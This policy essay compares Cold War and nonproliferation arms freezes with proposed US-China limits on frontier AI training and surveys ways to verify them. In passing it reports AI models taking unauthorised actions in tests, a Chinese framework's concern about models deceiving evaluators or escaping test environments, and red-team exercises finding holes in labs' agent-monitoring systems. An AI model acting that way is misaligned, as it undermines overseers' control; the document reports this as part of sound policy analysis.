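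Historians disagree about whether Nixon could have stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from putting multiple warheads on their missiles. The diplomat Raymond Garthoff, who took part in the talks, thought Washington had missed an opportunity. Henry Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world of multiple warheads. But each side had proposed a ban that the other could not accept. The American proposal would have required inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviet one would have let Moscow keep testing until it caught up. John Maurer, in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), argues that Nixon's officials disagreed among themselves and that some saw SALT as a way to limit the number of weapons, where the Soviet Union was gaining, while the United States competed in technology.

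A cap on training compute would have a similar limitation to the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, because developers could still improve their algorithms and have models reason for longer. Such a cap could still be useful. Although the freeze didn't limit the quantity that mattered most by the end of its five years, it stopped a Soviet launcher build-up that had been going on for years and gave both governments practice in counting each other's forces.

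### The frozen reactors in North Korea

In the early 1990s international inspectors found evidence that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In the resulting crisis, the United States came close to bombing the nuclear site at Yongbyon in June 1994. On 21 October the two countries signed a staged agreement, the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze a small working reactor, a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and the construction of two larger reactors. In return the United States promised to organise the supply of two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and of 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. North Korea would dismantle the frozen facilities as the new reactors neared completion.

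Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stayed at Yongbyon and monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. North Korea did not have to account fully for the plutonium it had already produced until a large part of the new reactors was complete. American intelligence thought it might already have enough for one or two bombs. The agreement did not cover North Korea's missiles. In practice, it did not cover enriched uranium, the other route to a bomb, either, although the text referred to an earlier promise not to build enrichment plants.

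The freeze lasted for eight years. A rule of thumb gives an idea of what it prevented. Reactors of this type make about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat they produce for a day. The two unfinished reactors would have produced roughly 1,000 megawatts of heat between them. If they ran on 80% of days, they would have made

1,000 × 292 × 0.9 g ≈ 263 kg

of plutonium a year, or enough for more than 40 bombs at 6 kg each. North Korea never completed either of them.

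In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret enrichment programme. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then extracted enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs from the 8,000 used fuel rods stored under the agreement. It tested its first weapon in October 2006.

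People still argue about who wrecked the agreement. North Korea was buying enrichment technology from a Pakistani network during the freeze, which breached at least the spirit of the agreement. The United States was years late with the reactors, and builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002. Some officials in the Bush administration wanted to end the agreement anyway. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, argues in *Hinge Points* (2023) that ending the freeze was a bad mistake even if the suspicions about enrichment were correct. That seems right, because enrichment was then at an early stage and the plutonium was ready to use. Critics can answer that the freeze left North Korea with the fuel rods, which let it resume its weapons program quickly.

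### Iran's interim deal and its successor

By late 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and had a stock of uranium enriched to almost 20%, a level that takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. On 24 November Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. From January 2014, for six months at first, it stopped enriching above 5%, diluted or converted the 20% stock, installed no more centrifuges and halted most work on a reactor that could have produced plutonium. It could keep enriching to 5% with the machines already running. Inspectors gained daily access to both enrichment plants. In return, Iran received sanctions relief that the United States estimated at about $7 billion, while the main sanctions stayed in place.

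The negotiators needed two extensions, but on 14 July 2015 they reached a much larger agreement. Iran would enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years, and for fifteen it would keep no more than 300 kg of uranium gas, enriched to at most 3.67%. The aim was to lengthen the breakout time, which here means the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Each of the old centrifuges does about 0.9 units of enrichment work a year. Starting from natural uranium, a bomb takes roughly 4,800 units, so the permitted machines would need

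4,800 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.05 years

Before the agreement, the American government estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months, because Iran had more centrifuges and a large stock of partly enriched uranium to start from. The agreement therefore limited both.

The US Senate approved neither the interim deal nor the larger agreement as a treaty. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but on 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the larger agreement and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in 2019. It started enriching uranium to 60% in 2021, and by June 2025 the IAEA estimated that it had about 440 kg at that level, enough for around ten bombs after further enrichment. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month. In September 2026, after another American war with Iran,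 the United States and China were still asking Iran to honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Supporters of the 2015 agreement blame the withdrawal for what followed. Opponents reply that the main limits would have expired between 2025 and 2031 anyway, that missiles were outside the agreement, and that Iran would have ended up with better centrifuges and international acceptance. The two sides disagree about what would have happened in those later years, and nobody can check that now. The interim deal is less controversial. It served its purpose by stopping the most dangerous work for long enough to negotiate something better.

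### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The United States and China have agreed to much less on AI than rivals did in any of these four agreements. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement of principle, and neither side had to disclose anything about its command systems.

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry described the AI talks there as the first round of the dialogue and as part of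 the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue in November. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When asked whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules, though it will also keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

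The analysis in War on the Rocks classifies the channel and the dialogue as confidence-building measures. They would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. They therefore do not limit training or require any company to delay a run.

Measures like these can still be useful. Washington and Moscow used their 1963 hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misunderstanding each other. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents between their navies, and in 1975 the Helsinki Final Act extended confidence-building across Europe. The hotline eventually led to centres for reducing nuclear risk, whose remit the two countries widened in 2013 to cover cyber crises. In October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in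 the American election. According to the same analysis, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. A quick call to the right office could matter a good deal in such a case.

But voluntary channels tend to fail when relations are bad, which is when states need them most. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to Lim and Kok. China suspended talks on safety at sea in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and the talks resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. They are now running normally, and the two militaries held a round in Shanghai in November 2026. A separate group on crisis communication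 had met in Washington earlier that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the AI dialogue to include sharing good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no restriction on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or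 only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The Shenzhen meeting was a summit, separate from the second round of the AI dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the second round for 27 November. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is uncertain whether the round took place, as there appears to be no public account of it or of any result as of early December. Relations had meanwhile worsened again. According to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, American departments warned companies on 30 November about growing risks in China, and Beijing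 accused Washington of smearing China, but Trump and Xi still expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

These steps gain no time for safety research, but they may slightly reduce the risk of an accidental war and could leave both governments better prepared for a harder agreement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an incident channel depends only on shared vulnerabilities, not on trust, and that agreed contact points and categories of incident would help officials establish the facts early in a crisis. Researchers from both countries are also starting to work together on harder questions, including how each country might check the other's commitments (Shih, Song et al., 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*).

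### Freezing a lead or giving it away

China objects that pacing would preserve an American lead. On 14 September a reporter asked its foreign ministry about calls to slow frontier development and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. A spokesman replied that threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the reply was a response to Amodei's framing and did not show what Beijing thinks of any particular mechanism. Amodei had combined pacing with measures to keep the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China, stopping unauthorised distillation and preventing the theft of weights.

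An opinion article in The Brussels Times sets out the economic side of the objection. It argues that a slowdown that also bound China would preserve the American lead. China is narrowing the gap in models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so it would be accepting a limit just as its advantages begin to matter.

American officials have the opposite fear, that restraint would hand the lead to China. Bessent says that the United States must stay ahead and that its best defence against dangerous Chinese models is having its laboratories at the frontier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump has been somewhat more open to rules. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that both presidents want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that he would reject rules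 that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

Which fear is justified depends on the design of the limit. Suppose that American developers are seven months ahead, as Finke assumes. If both countries stopped all progress on the same day, that lead would last as long as the freeze, and China's complaint would be fair. If they instead agreed on a common ceiling at the level of today's best American model, Chinese developers could keep improving and, at their present speed, reach it in about seven months. The lead would then be gone, and the United States would have much more reason to complain than China. Export controls would make the lead last longer, because Chinese developers short of chips would take more time to reach the ceiling and might never reach it.

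A compromise might set the same ceiling on training for both countries and let the United States keep some advantage elsewhere, for example in the number of chips that serve customers. SALT struck a similar balance in 1972. The Soviet Union received higher ceilings on launchers, while the United States had more warheads and bombers, which the agreement did not limit. Each government could tell its critics at home that it hadn't lost. For a similar deal on AI, both governments would have to value the balance more than the chance of winning outright. That is difficult because many people in Washington expect somebody to win the AI race, whereas neither superpower in 1972 expected to win a nuclear war.

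The two countries partly agree on the danger itself. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 names the risk of models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, Zhao told The Indian Express. The framework is guidance and does not give outside evaluators a right of access during training. Zhao thinks the most practical subjects for cooperation are incident notification, agents that nobody can control, and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups. Cooperation on these subjects would not require either country to slow down, which may be why it is practical.

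### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Governments owned the bombs, the missiles and the test sites, so a government that signed an agreement could usually carry it out by giving orders. Private companies train frontier models, so a treaty on training would bind them only after each country had passed laws and hired people to enforce them. The incident channel already has this problem. Lim and Kok describe the private sector as missing from the proposal, and a government cannot report what a company has not told it. OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face only about eight days after it began, so even a perfect line between Washington and Beijing would have carried no warning for the first week. This obstacle can be overcome. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit private chemical plants, and most of the industry accepts it, though those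 companies were giving up very little business.

A state saves money when it stops testing nuclear weapons, but limits on frontier training would cost AI companies a lot of money. These companies sell their models and have borrowed heavily in the expectation of selling better ones. The Brussels Times reports that the largest American cloud companies have issued more than $350 billion in bonds in 2026. AI companies could still sell today's models, which would reduce the loss, but investors have paid for growth. The nuclear agreements with North Korea and Iran included payment in oil, reactors or sanctions relief. Washington and Beijing have not said what they might offer each other in return for a slower pace. Relief from export controls is the obvious candidate, but it would also give China the means to train larger models.

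The third difference is that AI training is harder to detect. An underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and within hours seismologists in many countries can estimate its location and size. In 1972 a satellite photograph was enough to count silos. A training run produces no comparable signal. A satellite can photograph a data centre and its power lines, but the building looks the same from above whether it is training a new model, answering customers' questions or running safety research. The 1963 negotiators could drop the part of the ban they couldn't check and still have a useful treaty, because the tests in the atmosphere were both harmful and visible. With AI, the most visible activity is the sale of finished models to the public, while some of the most dangerous work may happen inside a company before outsiders know the model exists.

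## How compliance with a training limit can be checked

Satellites cannot show what chips are computing, so checking a training limit requires evidence from inside the data centre, from the chip supply chain or from the people involved. It also requires a commitment precise enough to check.

### Turning a promise into claims

No outsider can test the statement "we have slowed down", because it compares a company's progress with the progress it would otherwise have made. A checkable claim is about particular chips, sites, runs or uses, and some possible finding would prove it false. Anthropic could restate its postponement of pretraining as four such claims:

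1. The company controls a stated number of training-capable chips, with listed serial numbers.
2. All of them are at listed sites.
3. No training run above a stated number of FLOP started on them before a stated date in January.
4. Until that date, the chips only served listed models or ran experiments below a stated size.

An inspector could disprove the first claim by finding an unlisted chip, and the third by finding the log of a large run. The later claims depend on the earlier ones, because an honest account of every run at the listed sites is weak evidence of compliance if the company also rents a cluster elsewhere.

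Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives other examples of claims to check, such as that a cluster is running one specific model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run is using code and data agreed in advance. Amodo, which builds tools for such checks, wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check compliance with several rules and others with only one.

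It is hardest to prove that something did not happen. A developer can prove that it trained a model by producing the model, but it has no similar way to prove that it trained no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists this asymmetry among the main challenges, along with a trade-off between transparency and security, since inspectors who see more could also steal more.

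*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checks on the work a developer has declared from checks for undeclared work. For declared work, inspectors have to check whether the developer produced its models as it says and whether those models have the required properties. They also have to rule out undeclared work at both known and hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that these checks don't show whether the rule itself is a good one. A model could still be dangerous even if inspectors proved that its training run stayed below a FLOP cap.

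### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

In a November 2026 paper, Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verifying claims about AI, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

Oversight relies on people, such as inspectors, auditors and regulators, who visit sites, read records and ask questions. It needs no new technology, but it needs competent staff and a legal right to inspect, both of which are scarce. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that developers in the EU, the United States and China report on their own systems, and that this does not replace outside checks. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal centre for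 testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several agencies share the work, and no central body specialises in it.

A developer can prove compliance with evidence that others can check without seeing its secrets. A simple building block is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If a developer hands over the hash of its training log every evening, any later change to the log would produce a different hash, although the hash does not show that the original log was true. Lawfare describes more advanced techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and convince another party that the right program ran on the right data, while revealing only the result. An inspector could learn that a training run stayed below a cap and nothing else about it. Even a valid proof covers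 only the runs that the developer reports.

This approach also has support in China. After Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by American models during controlled tests, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argued that AI safety requires proof rather than promises (Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*).

Checks can be built into chips, cables and buildings, so that the evidence comes from equipment the operator cannot easily alter. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* needs special verification hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre, vetted by both sides, that can analyse the results in private. The Oxford report concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

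In practice, the three approaches depend on each other. A device on a cable might record the traffic between chips, a hash would make any later change to the record detectable, and an inspector would have to confirm that nobody had tampered with the device.

### What each mechanism can and cannot show

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people, and believe that a complete version of any one could verify compliance alone. Their working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips in use for several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers much of the same ground but starts from physical inspections. It found that most technical approaches would need years of research before use, and that greater access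 could often take their place. A government that needed to verify compliance sooner could send people to count chips and install cameras.

**On the chip.** Some AI chips already have security features that allow only approved software to start, or that hide a customer's data from the machine's owner. Engineers could extend these features so that a chip records its activity for confidential analysis. This would give inspectors the most detailed view of any layer, but they would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip, which would be difficult for a rival state. A simpler feature would confirm only the chip's location. The chip would sign a message with a secret key, and servers in known places would time its reply. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km from the server.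 The method fails if somebody extracts the key.

Chips that train a model together exchange a lot of data, and a network tap on the cables between them can copy it. Analysts would then compare the traffic with the work the developer declared. A related design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, places a sealed processor next to the AI chip. This processor can save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

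Inspectors could also restrict the cables that connect chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. Such a group can serve customers but cannot usefully join a large training run. For a model with 10¹² weights of one byte each, adjustments to all the weights take up about one terabyte and need more than nine days to pass through a link of 10 megabits a second. If the 128 chips together produce 100,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes a token, that output needs only a third of the link. Training methods that need less communication would weaken the restriction.

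A known workload on a known cluster should use a predictable amount of electricity. Inspectors could measure a cluster's power use and rerun a few randomly chosen pieces of its declared work on another cluster that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. They would then check whether the declared work accounts for the measured power use. Researchers have not yet found a reliable way to detect code and data designed to pass such a check, and no jointly trusted clusters exist.

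To check a limit on capability, an inspector has to know that the model being tested is the one the company uses. A sealed computing environment can run a mutually approved test without revealing either side's secrets to the other, and comparing hashes can confirm that the weights are the same. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would withstand an attack by a determined state. The tests are also limited, because nobody can yet put a firm upper bound on what a model can do.

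Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence can help check any claim about compliance. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret project is more likely to be reported if more people work on it. If each of 200 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%. With 20 people it would be 18%. Loyalty and fear make people's decisions less independent than this calculation assumes, and a secret project needs fewer people as AI does more of the work.

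The table compares the mechanisms. Its ratings of intrusiveness are rough.

| Mechanism | What it observes | What it misses | Intrusiveness | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Number and location of chips | What the chips compute; undeclared sites | High | Yes |
| Chip location signals | Approximate position | What the chips compute | Low | Not securely enough |
| On-chip records | Work in detail | Chips without the feature | High unless the analysis is confidential | Only the basic security features |
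| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Chips without a tap | High unless the analysis is confidential | No |
| Power sensors and repeated work | Total activity; accuracy of sampled work | Purpose of unexplained activity | Medium | Only some of the parts |
| Bandwidth limits | Whether chips can join a large run | Content of the work; small experiments | Low for secrets, but needs access to the site | Nearly; needs small changes to existing equipment |
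| Private model tests | Results for one model | Other models; abilities the tests do not reveal | Medium | Minimal versions |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever staff know | Small, loyal teams | Low | Yes |
| Interviews | Whatever staff will say or let slip | Successful lies | Medium | Yes |
| National intelligence | Purchases, hiring, communications | Well-hidden projects | High | Yes |

Any mechanism that gives inspectors a close view can also be abused. Baker and colleagues worry that secrets could be stolen and that whoever runs the system could gain too much power. They would therefore limit the system to large clusters and require several parties to approve any action against a violator.

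### Checking a sample of racks

Inspectors cannot examine every rack at a large site, but they do not have to. Suppose the operator is misusing 2% of the racks and inspectors check 150 at random. Each check has a 98% chance of landing on an innocent rack, so the chance of finding at least one misused rack is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The size of the site makes little difference. At a site with 1,500 racks, where 150 is a tenth of the total, the figure is about 96%. The share of racks misused matters much more. The number of checks needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by that share, or about 600 if the operator misuses 0.5% of the racks and 3,000 if it misuses 0.1%.

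The calculation assumes that an inspector will recognise misuse whenever they check a misused rack. If the test detects misuse only half the time, 150 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one misused rack. A test that wrongly flags 1% of compliant racks would raise at least one false alarm in more than three-quarters of inspections of this size. These false alarms could cause the kind of distrust seen in the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests.

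Inspection works only if the operator cannot remove evidence before the inspectors arrive. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes making the operator commit to its records before anyone chooses which ones to examine. Network taps capture what each machine did, and once the record is fixed, entries are chosen at random and examined in a room with no outside connection. Inspectors can therefore sample last month's work as well as today's, which gives them many chances to detect a training run that lasts for months.

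Even if inspectors find no violations, their result covers only the racks they sampled from, so it cannot rule out violations at a secret data centre elsewhere in the country.

### Work and sites that nobody declared

At known sites, inspectors can supplement sampling by accounting for how the chips were used over time. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose inspectors can confirm how 97% of those hours were used. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, the remaining 3% would be enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is three times the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so the inspectors could not rule out a violation. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, however, it would take more than two and a half years for the unconfirmed hours to add up to a violation.

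Scher and Thiergart would look for hidden sites by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. A covert data centre may be hard to spot, and better methods of distributed training could let many small sites act as one, but the chip supply chain passes through a few companies. Inspectors would compare the number of chips made with the number they can find. This requires good records. If records show that 5 million chips entered a country and inspectors find 4.9 million, the missing 100,000 might have broken down, or they might be in a cluster about as large as the one Fithian thinks trained GPT-6 Astra.

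Power use can narrow the search for large training runs. A developer would need about 16,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in six months. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw 22 megawatts, as much as a sizeable factory, and would need a substantial grid connection or their own generators. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would take only about 160 chips and 0.2 megawatts, comparable to a supermarket, so electricity use would not reveal the run.

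The remaining option is intelligence work, such as tracing purchases, recruitment and communications. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups ten methods partly by how much help they need from the suspected state, and intelligence needs the least. But a government may be unable to share its evidence without exposing the source. A right to inspect on suspicion would help. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right.

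### Which limits are easiest to check

A halt to the production of training-capable chips is probably the easiest limit to verify. Advanced chip factories are few, enormous and impossible to move quickly. Their owners know much about the designs they manufacture, and engineers can take finished chips apart to see whether they match those designs. Chips that customers already own are harder to check, because inspectors have to find them first.

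Very large pretraining runs are relatively easy to check because they occupy tens of thousands of closely connected chips for months, use a lot of power and involve many employees. Smaller runs show fewer of these signs, so a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP is much easier to check than one of 10²⁴. To check a limit on capability, inspectors must instead test a company's most capable model and be sure that the company has not hidden a better one.

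Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. Power readings alone may not distinguish the two. A bandwidth limit would help, since the updated weights have to reach the chips that produce the next attempts. Without one, inspectors would need to see the code, or at least have a trusted program examine it.

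A waiting period before new models can be used in AI research is even harder to check. An engineer who asks a model to improve a training program uses the same chips in the same way as a customer who asks it to improve a payroll program, and only the text differs. Companies already block forbidden uses with classifiers, programs that sort requests by content, and they could add AI research to the list. Scher thinks that would be fairly easy, but that proving to outsiders that the classifier covers everything would be much harder.

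Scher's paper lists 28 candidate mechanisms for checking a ban on AI research itself, without settling which research a treaty should forbid. Such a ban is hard to check because developing a new idea can take very little hardware. Scher cites Peter Barnett's study of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of those advances with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total, which eight such chips could perform in about four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

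Researchers need large clusters to find out which ideas are worth keeping, because ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones. If inspectors review the code of every large run for unfamiliar methods, a secret group cannot use the monitored clusters to scale up its discoveries. It also helps inspectors that the people who can advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Scher guesses that outlawing this research would cut effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

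Scher favours automated code review for companies that declare themselves, using a program that reports only possible violations and keeps everything else private. Human auditors could also work at these companies full time, as inspectors from the US nuclear regulator have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and it gets worse if AI systems learn to do the research, because a hidden project would then need chips but hardly any people. He remains unsure how well countries could verify a research ban, and he warns that a government could misuse the same tools to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

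### Evaluators inside the companies

The check that has come furthest in practice is the embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. In September 2026 Amodei promised such access at Anthropic and called it the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable. Evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He cited the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

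Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six people from METR, an AI evaluator, employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without approval, but Anthropic may remove material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. Other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of three levels, including the biosafety group SecureBio, need permission to publish.

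These terms address some complaints about earlier arrangements. After a voluntary pilot with several companies in early 2026, METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that future assessments needed clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. A reader's comment below the report points to a footnote in which METR acknowledges that companies could have left the process at any time without anyone being told, and that it had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions.

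Short visits have already turned up problems. METR lists a three-week exercise, published in October, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several. METR has since published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report. But it had already reviewed Anthropic reports before the company gave it employee-level access, so the new reviews alone do not show how much the access added.

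Critics doubt that the arrangement is big enough or open enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners. John Strand, who runs another security firm, calls the same announcement the best news he had seen all week. In early December Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that the companies deserve credit for letting evaluators in, but are not giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

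That concern has some basis, since each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, if a company decides case by case what is too valuable to show, evaluators may see the least of the most important parts of a training run.

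Clearer labels for what an audit covers would help outsiders judge the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of assurance levels that specify what different audits can and cannot establish. It recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of models and its security.

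Anthropic's own limits suit this kind of check. An evaluator with access to the training clusters' schedules could confirm that pretraining had not begun, and usage records for a new model would show whether anyone had used it for capabilities work during the 14-day wait. Both checks need honest records and enough access, but no new hardware. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, which would stop a company from ending the arrangement when it became inconvenient. A foreign government would have a further doubt, because it would be relying on an American non-profit's account of what an American company had let the non-profit see.

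## What can be agreed when checking is weak

Governments have often signed arms agreements knowing that some cheating would go undetected. During the Cold War, American officials asked whether verification was "adequate". Paul Nitze, who negotiated with Moscow for several presidents, told the Senate in 1988 that this meant the United States could detect any militarily significant Soviet violation early enough to deny the Soviet Union the benefit. A few hidden missiles among thousands would not have been significant.

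Verification can miss the start of a prohibited project and still detect it before it is finished, as happened with a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only at the edges of a country, and this one was deep in Siberia. American satellites spotted it in 1983, some time after construction began but years before it could be finished. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

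### Breakout, detection and response

Breakout time is the time a party that abandons a limit needs to gain a decisive advantage from doing so. Verification is adequate if

detection time + response time < breakout time

Suppose a country that secretly resumed training would need 12 months to gain such an advantage. If its rival needs seven months to notice and three to respond, the rival has two months to spare. If the response takes six months instead, the rival finishes a month too late, so the same inspections are no longer adequate.

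The IAEA aims to notice within about a month if 8 kg of separated plutonium goes missing, because a state could quickly turn it into a bomb. It allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, which takes much more work to turn into a bomb. Nobody has comparable numbers for AI, because nobody knows how much secret training would be decisive.

A government can also satisfy the inequality without better inspectors. It can lengthen its rival's breakout time by negotiating a lower limit on chips, or shorten its own response time by keeping a large training run ready to start. But a run on standby looks like preparation for cheating.

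### When compliance pays

Whether a party complies also depends on what it stands to win and lose. Let p be the probability that others detect cheating in time to respond. Compared with complying, undetected cheating gains G and detected cheating costs L, so the expected gain from cheating is

(1 − p)G − pL

Compliance pays when this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ G / (G + L)

The table gives the lowest detection probability that makes compliance pay.

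| Gain from undetected cheating (G) | Cost of detected cheating L = 3 | Cost of detected cheating L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 9% |
| 3 | 50% | 23% |
| 10 | 77% | 50% |
| 30 | 91% | 75% |

Heavier penalties make up for weaker checks, but they are difficult to impose on a superpower. The relevant p is also lower than the best inspection methods might suggest. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely, so the whole system is roughly as good as its weakest part. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into keeping chips out of uncontrolled hands, finding undeclared capacity, and stopping declared capacity from escaping control. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching misuse at declared sites but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, p is about 30%. With L = 3, that is enough to deter cheating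 when G is 1 but far too little when G is 10.

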